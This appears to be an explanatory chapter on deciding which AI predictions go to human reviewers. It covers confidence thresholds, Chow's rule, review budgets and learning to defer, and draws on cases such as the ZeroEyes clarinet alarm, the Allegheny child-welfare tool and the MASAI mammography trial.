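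The training data may include a few cases from the unfamiliar group. Young shows that developers need a larger dataset when the group is rarer. If one case in 10,000 comes from the group, they need on the order of 10,000 cases before they learn much about it.

Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can be a poor guide to this uncertainty. In one idealised form of training, the networks come to agree completely while the true uncertainty stays the same, so the ensemble gives no warning. In another, the amount of disagreement depends on the scale of the networks' random starting values, which engineers choose. An organisation should therefore not count on an ensemble to catch cases from a group absent from its training data. The good results for ensembles on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this, because they came from photographs like those in the training set.

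Some researchers think two categories are too few. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that people use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different concepts, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes a proposal to place sources of uncertainty on a spectrum instead. To route a case well, an organisation mainly needs to know what information would settle it and who could get that information.

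### What would settle the case

A second opinion can settle an ambiguous case if the first reader missed something. But if informed people have seen the same evidence and still disagree, another reader only adds an opinion, and the answer may depend on how the organisation combines opinions. Suppose five radiologists estimate the probability of a disease as 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30. Three think it is probably absent, so a majority vote gives "absent". The average is 0.59, so a rule that uses the average gives "present".

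In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used averaging to set the correct answers for an experiment on chest X-rays. They also tried other rules, such as counting a disease as present if the average was above 0.3 instead of 0.5. Their main findings held under all the alternatives. Those that gave yes-or-no answers matched the original in at least 88.9% of cases, so the "correct" answer depended on the rule in up to about one case in nine. Experts often disagree in other fields too, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury coders.

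Reducing the average of several opinions to a single label hides disagreement. Cases with averages of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled "present", and a reviewer who calls the first "absent" is marked wrong. If the organisation keeps the individual opinions, it can at least tell a careless reviewer from one who took the minority side of a close question.

Sometimes people disagree about what a rule means rather than about the facts. More evidence cannot settle whether the falling-box injury was a slip or overexertion, so the answer depends on which reviewer gets the report. Someone with authority over the coding manual has to decide which takes priority, and reviewers can then apply that decision to every similar case.

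Unfamiliar cases usually need a specialist. A biologist may recognise a species of diatom that is not among the software's 759 classes, while a general reviewer might do no better than the software. The specialist also needs a way to answer "none of these", because a form that lists only the model's classes would force them to give a wrong answer. Once labelled, these cases can be used in the next round of training to supply the kind of data that Young's example lacks.

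When context is missing, a reviewer's skill matters less than access to the missing fact. In the earlier worked example, the model would have been right on 550 of 1,000 routed cases and reviewers were right on 750. Suppose that half of those cases depend on a fact outside the input. Reviewers who can look it up get 90% of that half right and 60% of the other half, for a total of 750. If the organisation keeps the same threshold but shows the same reviewers only what the model saw, and their accuracy on the first half falls to 55%, the total drops to 575. Review then adds only 25 correct decisions instead of 200.

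### The clarinet alarm

On 9 December 2025, police rushed to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after a camera system raised an alarm about a person with a rifle. The supposed rifle was a student's clarinet, and the system came from ZeroEyes, whose software searches live security video for visible guns. The case shows how much can depend on facts outside the picture. It isn't evidence about low-confidence detections, because the software's confidence in this one is not public and the company says its staff review every detection, whatever the confidence.

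According to ZeroEyes, an image appears on an analyst's screen with a green box around the suspected gun. The analyst enhances the image, which can take less than a second, and either presses a "dispatch" button or marks a false positive. The analysts, who have police or military backgrounds, also judge the person's behaviour and surroundings and check other camera angles if any are available (ZeroEyes, 2026). The company says verification can take as little as three to five seconds (ZeroEyes, 2026).

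The image that the analysts passed on was alarming. In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo said the student appeared to be aiming at a door and looked like a shooter. According to the police report described in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, he wore camouflage and a tactical vest and held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". He told the officer he was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for the school's Christmas-themed dress-up day.

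The school knew about the dress-up day, but neither news report mentions anyone telling the analysts. As an invented example, suppose that on ordinary days one in five images like this shows a real gun, which is odds of 1 to 4. If harmless students are 50 times as likely to look like this on a dress-up day, the odds for the same image fall to 1 to 200, or a probability of about 0.5%. A school might still want someone to check at 0.5%, perhaps by calling the front office before sending armed police.

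While the officer was still searching the school, dispatchers told him that the weapon might be a band instrument. The Washington Post reports that the dispatchers had looked more closely at the flagged image, but WKMG News 6 reports that the new information came from the school's security cameras. If the Post is right, the image alone was enough to raise doubt, and the analysts might have caught the mistake by looking longer, even without local knowledge.

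Alaimo denied that the company had erred. He said it was better to send police than not to, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. But ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions* promises customers that an alert is "a real threat that requires a response". It also says that the company prioritizes detecting guns over avoiding false positives in its software, because analysts filter out the false positives. Analysts who forward doubtful images filter out fewer of them, and police who expect a real threat may act as if there is one. Forwarding doubtful images is therefore reasonable only if analysts state their doubt in the alert.

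Both kinds of error are harmful. The false alarm put a school into lockdown, and students hid in the band room while an officer searched for a gunman. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told the Post that false reports can also lead to dangerous encounters with armed police and to alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a different company's detector missed his gun because he was too far from the cameras. Analysts could not have corrected that error because the software had flagged nothing for them to review.

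Reviewers can correctly cancel a false alarm and still not prevent a police response. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland who had been eating Doritos. A lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The company's monitoring staff forwarded the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17, the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers began arriving at 7:23 and, the lawsuit alleges, handcuffed four teenagers at gunpoint.

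The principal made the decision without knowing that the alert had been cancelled. Maryland's education inspector general found that users who enlarged an image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts were justified, because they involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

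### Wrong risk scores in child-welfare calls

Reviewers can correct a model when they have their own access to the facts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff decide whether to "screen in" a call about possible abuse or neglect, or send it for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to predict the risk to the children as a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

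The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros returned from its databases. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls the county had to investigate by law.

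The staff used the tool but often overrode it. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share they screened in among calls that should have received the mandatory label, based on the recalculated score, rose from 58% to 71%. They screened out 34% of all calls that carried the label and 43% of those that carried it by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

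Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, staff showed a clear tendency to correct it only near the top of the scale.

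Besides the score, the staff had the caller's report and access to the county's records, which still held the correct values for past welfare cases that the tool had read as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they could not test each factor separately because they were studying past decisions rather than running an experiment. They also ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

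In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Some mismatches arose because information about a family changed after the call. Among screened-in calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services after investigation, compared with 15% of the others. This is partial evidence that staff were responding to real signs of risk and not just happening to agree with the recalculated score.

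The hotline study shows that people can catch some errors caused by bad inputs if they can see the correct information themselves. It cannot show how well people handle the cases that are hardest for a model, because staff decided every call and calls were not routed by confidence.

### Patient history and chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues tested the value of extra information directly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read past cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists saw the chest X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

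The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used no information about the patient other than the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of what it could miss. A cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and it may look the same whether or not the patient has had a persistent cough. Pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has had a cough, but without one, blood is more plausible and cancer becomes more likely.

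Radiologists differ widely in skill, so the experiment compared each one's work across conditions. Most read a different set of patients in each condition. A group of 33 read every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart to make them less likely to remember the case. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. For each case, the radiologists gave a probability that a condition was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists set the diagnostic standard by the averaging rule described earlier. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

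Access to the history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the standard by 4.0%. The average distance across the experiment was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was only about 0.01. The specialists who set the standard had also seen the history, so the result shows closer agreement with informed experts, not with confirmed diagnoses. The improvement may have been larger for some patients, since a history changes the answer for some and is irrelevant for others.

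The AI prediction did not significantly improve the radiologists' assessments on average, with or without the history. Yet the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a condition above those without it (an AUROC of 0.85), and seeing its prediction moved their probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's. The prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but made assessments worse when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

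To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the two opinions:

log of final odds = b × AI evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds.

An ideal reader would have b = d = 1 and count only the evidence that the AI added to their own. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. Underweighting the AI would, by itself, have lost some of the benefit without doing harm. But the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, though it came from the same X-ray they had read. A radiologist might notice a faint shadow and allow for it, then raise the probability again because the AI had responded to the same shadow. In 22.5% of assessments, the update implied by treating the AI as independent went in the opposite direction from the correct update, and in those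 cases the AI prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

The radiologists had useful information the AI lacked. Among cases with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who did not. An ideal combination of their judgement and the AI's would have had an AUROC of 0.88. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working without it were closer to the standard than the AI was, which supports sending those cases to people. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy Agarwal and colleagues found involved a radiologist in 51% of cases if missing a condition was considered harmful enough. In most of those cases, the radiologist did not see the AI's prediction.

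Part of this advantage depends on what data developers can give a model. CheXpert did not use patient histories, which are hard to collect for training because privacy rules require people to check the text. A model given the notes along with the X-ray would also have the information about the cough, and a hospital would have to measure again whether its radiologists did better on the uncertain cases.

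## Where to set the threshold for review

A higher threshold catches more errors but takes more staff time, so the best level depends on how much harm an error does compared with the time a review takes. Singh and colleagues trace Chow's rule for making this comparison to a 1970 paper.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right decision costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a review costs d. If the scores are calibrated, a prediction with a confidence of c is wrong with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost of deciding the case automatically is also 1 − c. Review is cheaper when

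1 − c > d, or c < 1 − d.

The best confidence threshold is 1 − d, where d is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8. With two classes, the model's confidence in its prediction is never below 0.5, so if a review costs more than half as much as an error, no case should go to review.

The rule depends on calibration. If predictions with a confidence score of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, the system decides those cases automatically at an expected loss of 0.3 each, when the loss from a review would have been 0.2.

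Errors often have different costs. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, and suppose that a miss (a false negative) costs 10 and a false alarm (a false positive) costs 1. Deciding "negative" has an expected cost of 10p, and deciding "positive" has an expected cost of 1 − p. If a review costs 0.2, including the reviewer's expected errors, the case should go to a reviewer when both automatic decisions cost more than that:

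10p > 0.2 and 1 − p > 0.2, or 0.02 < p < 0.8.

| Probability of positive | Cost of automatic negative | Cost of automatic positive | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Automatic negative |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Automatic positive |

A case with p = 0.10 is 90% likely to be negative, but it still goes to a reviewer because clearing it automatically has an expected cost of 1, five times the cost of the review. A case with p = 0.90 is 90% likely to be positive, and the system decides it without review. The model's confidence is 90% in both cases, so a single confidence threshold would treat them the same way, and the organisation needs two thresholds on p instead.

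In general, the lower threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a miss cost 20 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to 0.01 and the upper one would stay at 0.8. This could add many reviews in a field such as fraud detection, where p is very low in most cases.

Without reviewers, the system would switch from "negative" to "positive" at the probability where the two automatic decisions have the same expected cost. Singh and colleagues give this point as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, which here is 1/11, or about 0.09. At that point, either decision has an expected cost of 0.91. No case has a higher expected cost under its better automatic decision, so the system should never request a review that costs more than 0.91.

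### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

The figure of 0.2 treats a review as equally costly for every case. But a reviewer can only miss a positive if the case is positive, so the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes depends on p. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, include this in the cost of sending a case to a person:

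cost of review = s + p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × a × (cost of a false alarm),

where s is the cost of the reviewer's time, m is the share of positives the reviewer misses, and a is the share of negatives the reviewer wrongly flags.

Suppose the reviewer's time costs 0.1 and both error rates are 5%. With the same error costs as before, the expected cost of a review is 0.15 + 0.45p. That is still about 0.2 when p = 0.11, but the range of cases worth reviewing shrinks to between about 0.016 and 0.59. At p = 0.7, automatically calling the case positive has an expected cost of 0.30. Review is worse, because the 5% chance of missing a real positive alone adds 0.35. Review can therefore be a bad choice for a probable positive even when the reviewer is right 95% of the time.

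This calculation assumes that the reviewer's accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives do not vary with the probability the model gave. Kaza and colleagues assume this by treating the evidence the person uses and the evidence the software uses as independent given the true class. In practice, a blurred image may be difficult for both the person and the software. Some routing rules estimate how accurate a particular reviewer will be on each case.

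An organisation can also calculate the highest price worth paying for a review. Singh and colleagues do this by dividing the reduction in error costs by the number of cases reviewed. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 1,000 reviews prevented 200 errors, so the reviews were worthwhile if each cost less than a fifth as much as an error. Because this limit is an average, some reviews could still have cost more than they saved.

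### Risk–coverage curves

Many organisations cannot estimate the cost of an error. They can instead look at how the error rate among automatic decisions changes with coverage and choose a combination of the two that they can accept. This error rate, 1 − A in the earlier notation, is called the selective risk.

To draw a risk–coverage curve, engineers rank labelled cases from most to least confident, lower the threshold one case at a time, and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the seventh, ninth and tenth of ten ranked cases. The selective risk is zero at 60% coverage, 14% at 70%, 12.5% at 80% and 30% at 100%. The risk falls at 80% because the classifier is right on the eighth case, so lower coverage does not always mean lower risk.

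The curve can make the last few cases look safer than they are. In the earlier example, the error rate rises from 2% at 90% coverage to only 6.3% at 100%, but the classifier gets 450 of the last 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 45%. Chow's rule compares the cost of a review with the error rate among the cases at the margin, not with the average over all automatic decisions.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower values are better. N'gadi and colleagues, whose software identifies diatoms, report an area of 0.0061 and an overall accuracy of 95%. For a model with that accuracy, a random ranking would have an area of about 0.05 and a perfect one about 0.001, so most of the errors are among the predictions with the lowest confidence scores. But the area averages over every level of coverage, and an organisation will use only one.

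### Choosing a threshold on held-out cases

Engineers should choose the threshold on cases the model did not train on, because a model usually makes fewer errors on its training cases than on new ones. They should then test the chosen threshold on a third set of cases, because if they tried many thresholds and kept the one with the lowest error rate, that rate is probably low partly by luck.

A perfect result on a small number of cases can be weak evidence of a low error rate. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right. An organisation that wants to be 95% sure that its error rate is below 1% therefore needs to check about 300 automatic decisions and find no mistakes, or check more if it finds any. An algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk accounts for this uncertainty. The user sets a target error rate, such as 1%, and a limit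 on the probability that the true rate exceeds it, and the algorithm searches for a threshold that satisfies both.

N'gadi and colleagues used a simpler method for their diatom software. They split 35,447 images into 25,522 for training, 2,835 for setting the temperature and the threshold, and 7,090 for testing. They judged the automatic decisions by macro-F1, the average of each species' F1 score, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. This led to a higher threshold than overall accuracy would have, because one mistake on a species with few images can noticeably lower the average.

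On the test images, macro-F1 was 90.35% when the software classified everything and 99.01% on the 66.2% of images that passed the 0.934 threshold. That left about 2,400 images for a specialist. The software's overall accuracy was 95%, which means about 355 errors on the whole test set, so it had already classified at least 85% of the specialist's images correctly. An ecologist who needs reliable records of rare species may accept the extra review, but a laboratory with few specialists might prefer a lower threshold.

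The software sent every test image of some rare species to the specialist, including three species that each made up less than 0.3% of the training images. The 99.01% figure therefore doesn't show that it can identify those species. The set used to choose the threshold had fewer than four images per species on average, too few to set a reliable threshold for each one. A single threshold can also send predictions about some groups of people to review far more often than predictions about others.

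N'gadi and colleagues did not test how accurately specialists would classify the images sent to them. They note that many of these images showed small specimens or side views, which have fewer distinguishing features and are hard even for experienced taxonomists. The study shows that the software can select a reliable group of automatic decisions, but not how accurate the final records would be.

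### Two thresholds and a review budget

An organisation that can review only a certain share of its cases can look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best result within that limit. Muric and Minton did this in simulations of 10,000 cases. They drew the probabilities from a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated near 0 and the other near 1. They tried every combination of 30 lower thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50 and 30 upper thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99, and repeated each simulation 100 times.

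With equal numbers of high and low scores, the best F1 was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of the cases. Calculated from the same distributions, F1 is about 0.88 with no review and 0.96 with 40% reviewed. Reviewing the first 20% of cases therefore adds about 0.05 and reviewing the next 20% adds about 0.03, because the model was more likely to be right about the later cases. These figures assume calibrated scores and perfect reviewers.

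Which cases to review depends on the goal. If the goal is to maximise accuracy and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the reviewer should take the cases with p closest to 0.5. Without review, the chance of an error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at 0.5. If the goal is to maximise F1, the best cutoff for automatic decisions is half of the highest F1 the model can reach. For a model whose highest F1 is 0.90, the cutoff is 0.45, and the most useful cases to review may be those with p below 0.5.

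Muric and Minton also simulated mixtures with mostly high scores and mostly low scores. The mixture with mostly low scores needed far more review to reach the same F1. They attribute this to less confident predictions, but the two groups of scores are mirror images, so the average confidence is the same whichever group is larger. A better explanation is that F1 ignores correct negatives, so the same number of errors lowers F1 more when positives are rare. If the goal were accuracy, the two mixtures would need the same amount of review. An organisation looking for rare events could therefore hire too many or too few reviewers if it set its budget using the wrong measure.

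### Limited staff

When staff cannot review every case that Chow's rule would send them, they should start with the cases where review reduces expected loss the most. If the loss is 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a review, then reviewing a case with p = 0.10 reduces expected loss by 0.7, and reviewing one with p = 0.50 reduces it by 0.3. The case with p = 0.10 should come first, but a queue that puts the least confident predictions first would reverse that order.

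A staff shortage changes the thresholds in the same way as a higher review cost. If the review cost had to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to make the queue short enough, the range of cases sent to reviewers would narrow from 0.02–0.8 to 0.05–0.5.

An organisation can fix either the thresholds or the number of daily reviews. With fixed thresholds, the queue grows when there are more uncertain cases. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive each day, 10% go to review, and nine reviewers can each handle 120 a day. They receive 1,000 cases and have room for 1,080. If the share sent to review rises to 11%, they receive 1,100, and the backlog grows by 20 every day. Singh and colleagues point out that cases must arrive more slowly than staff can handle them or the queue will grow without limit. Delays can start before that point because cases don't arrive at a steady rate.

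Fixing the number of reviews keeps the queue manageable, but the effective thresholds change from day to day. A payment that would go to a reviewer on a quiet day may be approved automatically during a wave of fraud. Singh and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for conformal prediction, in which the system allows a higher error rate when reviewers are at capacity. This controls the workload by accepting more automatic errors, possibly when fraudsters are most active.

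A heavier load can also make reviewers less accurate. Kaza and colleagues therefore let a reviewer's error rates depend on w, the number of cases sent to that person in a fixed period. For each possible w, their method calculates how much lower the loss on each case would be with a review at that load than with the best automatic decision, and picks the w cases with the largest differences. It then chooses the w for which these differences have the highest total. This total reflects how sending one more case can reduce accuracy on all the others.

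They tested the method on a simulated radar screen, where participants clicked on objects to see details such as speed and altitude, then classified each object as hostile or non-hostile. Participants followed a decision tree that, if used correctly, catches 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of the others. The software used a simpler tree that catches 81% and wrongly flags 18%. In the first experiment, participants had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The system randomly classified any they didn't finish.

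Kaza and colleagues found that the results roughly matched a simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per object and so can finish ten in two minutes. With 15 objects, the person classifies ten and the system guesses the other five. That catches about 75% of hostile objects and wrongly flags about 20% of the others, which is worse than the software on both counts. Under this model, it would be better to leave the five extra objects to the software.

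In the second experiment, 14 participants each worked with two ways of selecting objects from batches of 30. One chose seven at random, and the other, the new method, rarely chose more than nine. The new method led to significantly lower error penalties, with a miss counted as 12 and a false alarm as 8. The experiment compared the method only with random selection, so it shows that choosing cases well helps, but not whether the method beats an ordinary threshold. In separate simulations, a version that chose cases well but kept the number of reviews constant did almost as well as the full method, so an organisation could keep its reviewers' workload steady without losing much.

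The experiment may understate how much a heavy load harms accuracy. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 participants from the first experiment. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the results do not cover fatigue over a long shift.

### How routing changes what reviewers see

Routing also changes the share of positives among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and software clears 9,500 payments, including 15 of the frauds. The reviewers get the other 500, of which 85 are fraudulent. About one in six of the payments they see is now fraudulent, up from one in 100. A reviewer who notices the change may start to flag doubtful payments that would previously have seemed harmless.

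Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial*, examined how radiologists read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. The set came from 379 women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and 379 who were not. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer for further tests (the sensitivity) and cleared 98% of the others (the specificity). For the study, three different radiologists read the same mammograms without knowing the share of cancers, and had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%.

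The study radiologists made more errors in total, with 72 misses and 124 false alarms compared with 147 misses and 6 false alarms in the original screening. But if each miss counts as ten false alarms, their total is 844, compared with 1,476 for the original screening. Flagging more cases can therefore be a sensible response to a list with many cancers. It would be a poor response in ordinary screening, where a specificity of 67% would mean recalling about a third of healthy women.

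Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the list and became more willing to flag it. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate this effect from other differences. Only the original radiologists had access to biopsy history and reported symptoms, and the study radiologists knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Half the women in the study had cancer, a much higher share than most review queues would contain.

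When the study radiologists read the mammograms again with AI output on the screen, their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%. Both moved towards the software's 69% and 96%, which came from a threshold calibrated for ordinary screening. An organisation therefore cannot assume that reviewers will be as accurate on routed cases as they were before routing, and has to measure their accuracy on those cases with the same information on the screen.

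### The MASAI trial

The largest test of AI-based routing in breast screening is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how software gave each examination in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them.

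Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. The software also flagged the roughly 1% with the highest risk, and the trial instructed radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they did not simply follow the software.

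The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for every examination |
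| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported procedure cut the number of readings by 44.2%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers and describes this as fewer missed cancers. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim.

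The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the extra cancers were invasive and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which suggests that many of the extra cancers were important to find.

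MASAI cannot show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the AI group differed from the standard group in other ways too. The software determined how many radiologists read each examination, but it also showed them a risk score and marked suspicious areas, and the marks alone might have helped them find more cancers. To isolate the effect of routing, a trial would have to give both groups the same scores and marks and vary only which examinations got a second reading.

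Lång and colleagues also meant the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists who knew an examination was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms, and those who knew it was high-risk to miss fewer cancers. This deliberately uses the kind of shift that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues observed. It also means that the radiologists' readings were not independent of the software, even before they turned on the marks.

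The trial routed examinations by risk rather than by uncertainty, though the two rankings may have been similar. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 72.3 of every 1,000 examinations with a score of 10, compared with 4.7 for scores of 8 or 9 and 0.2 for scores of 1 to 7. Even in the highest group, about 93% of examinations led to no cancer diagnosis at screening. When nearly all probabilities are below 0.5, a yes-or-no prediction is least certain for the examinations with the highest risk. The two rankings would differ in a field where the model often gives probabilities near 1.

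More importantly, a radiologist read every examination, so coverage was zero, unlike in the routing described so far. The trial supports replacing some second readings, but it did not test leaving any examination to software alone. In the same early analysis, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 readings. Ignoring false alarms, Chow's rule would favour clearing these examinations automatically only if missing a cancer cost less than about 5,000 times as much as one reading. This group may have included more cancers, because the six are only those found by radiologists who knew the software had rated the examinations low-risk.

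## Whether the reviewer will do better than the model

A low confidence score shows that the model may be wrong, but not whether a reviewer would be right. Suppose the model classifies 60 of 100 garbled injury reports correctly, and reviewers classify 50 correctly. On another 100 reports, which mention a machine used at only one factory, the model gets 90 right and reviewers who know the machine get 97 right. If the confidence scores match the model's accuracy, a threshold of 0.8 sends the garbled reports to reviewers and leaves the factory reports to the model.

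| Who decides | Garbled reports right | Factory reports right | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides everything | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Reviewers take the garbled reports | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Reviewers take the factory reports | 60 | 97 | 157 |

The threshold gives ten fewer right answers than the model alone, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and identify the reports the model most often gets wrong. Sending the factory reports to reviewers instead gives seven more right answers than the model alone, which is worthwhile if a review costs less than 7% as much as an error. Chow's rule cannot produce this arrangement, because it assigns every review the same cost however likely the reviewer is to be wrong.

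### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the reviewer's likely accuracy as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out to minimise the errors of the whole system:

error rate = average of [(1 − r(x)) × 1{f(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}].

Here f(x) is the model's prediction, m is the reviewer's answer and y is the right answer. The routing rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the reviewer and 0 otherwise, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A case therefore counts as an error only if the model or reviewer that decides it is wrong.

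The best possible rule sends a case to the reviewer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

A case should go to a reviewer when the reviewer's chance of being right on it is higher than the probability of the most likely class. If the reviewer's time also has a cost, the difference must be at least that cost divided by the cost of an error. If reviewers were equally accurate on every case, the rule would reduce to a single confidence threshold.

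One way to apply the rule is to train a classifier as usual, train a separate model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compare that model's estimate with the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this works badly. The cases come from two groups, the reviewer is always right about the larger one, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Training the classifier alone fits one line to both groups, and that line doesn't separate the classes in either. Training it together with the routing rule can send the larger group to the reviewer, so that the line fits the smaller group well.

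Joint training needs a smooth loss, because networks learn through small adjustments and a count of errors changes only in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as an extra class. The network that sorts injuries into strains, fractures and burns would get a fourth output, and softmax would turn the four outputs into shares, written q. The loss for each training case is

loss = −log q_y − 1{m = y} × log q_defer.

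The term −log q_y is the ordinary log-loss. The term with q_defer counts only if the reviewer got the case right, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises. If the reviewer got the case wrong, the network can lower its loss only by moving share to the right class, and some of that share comes from "defer".

Suppose the outputs are 2 for a strain, 1 for a fracture, 0 for a burn and 1 for "defer". The shares are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. If the injury is a strain, the ordinary log-loss is 0.63. If the reviewer also said "strain", the low share of "defer" adds 1.63 to the loss, so training raises the "defer" output as well.

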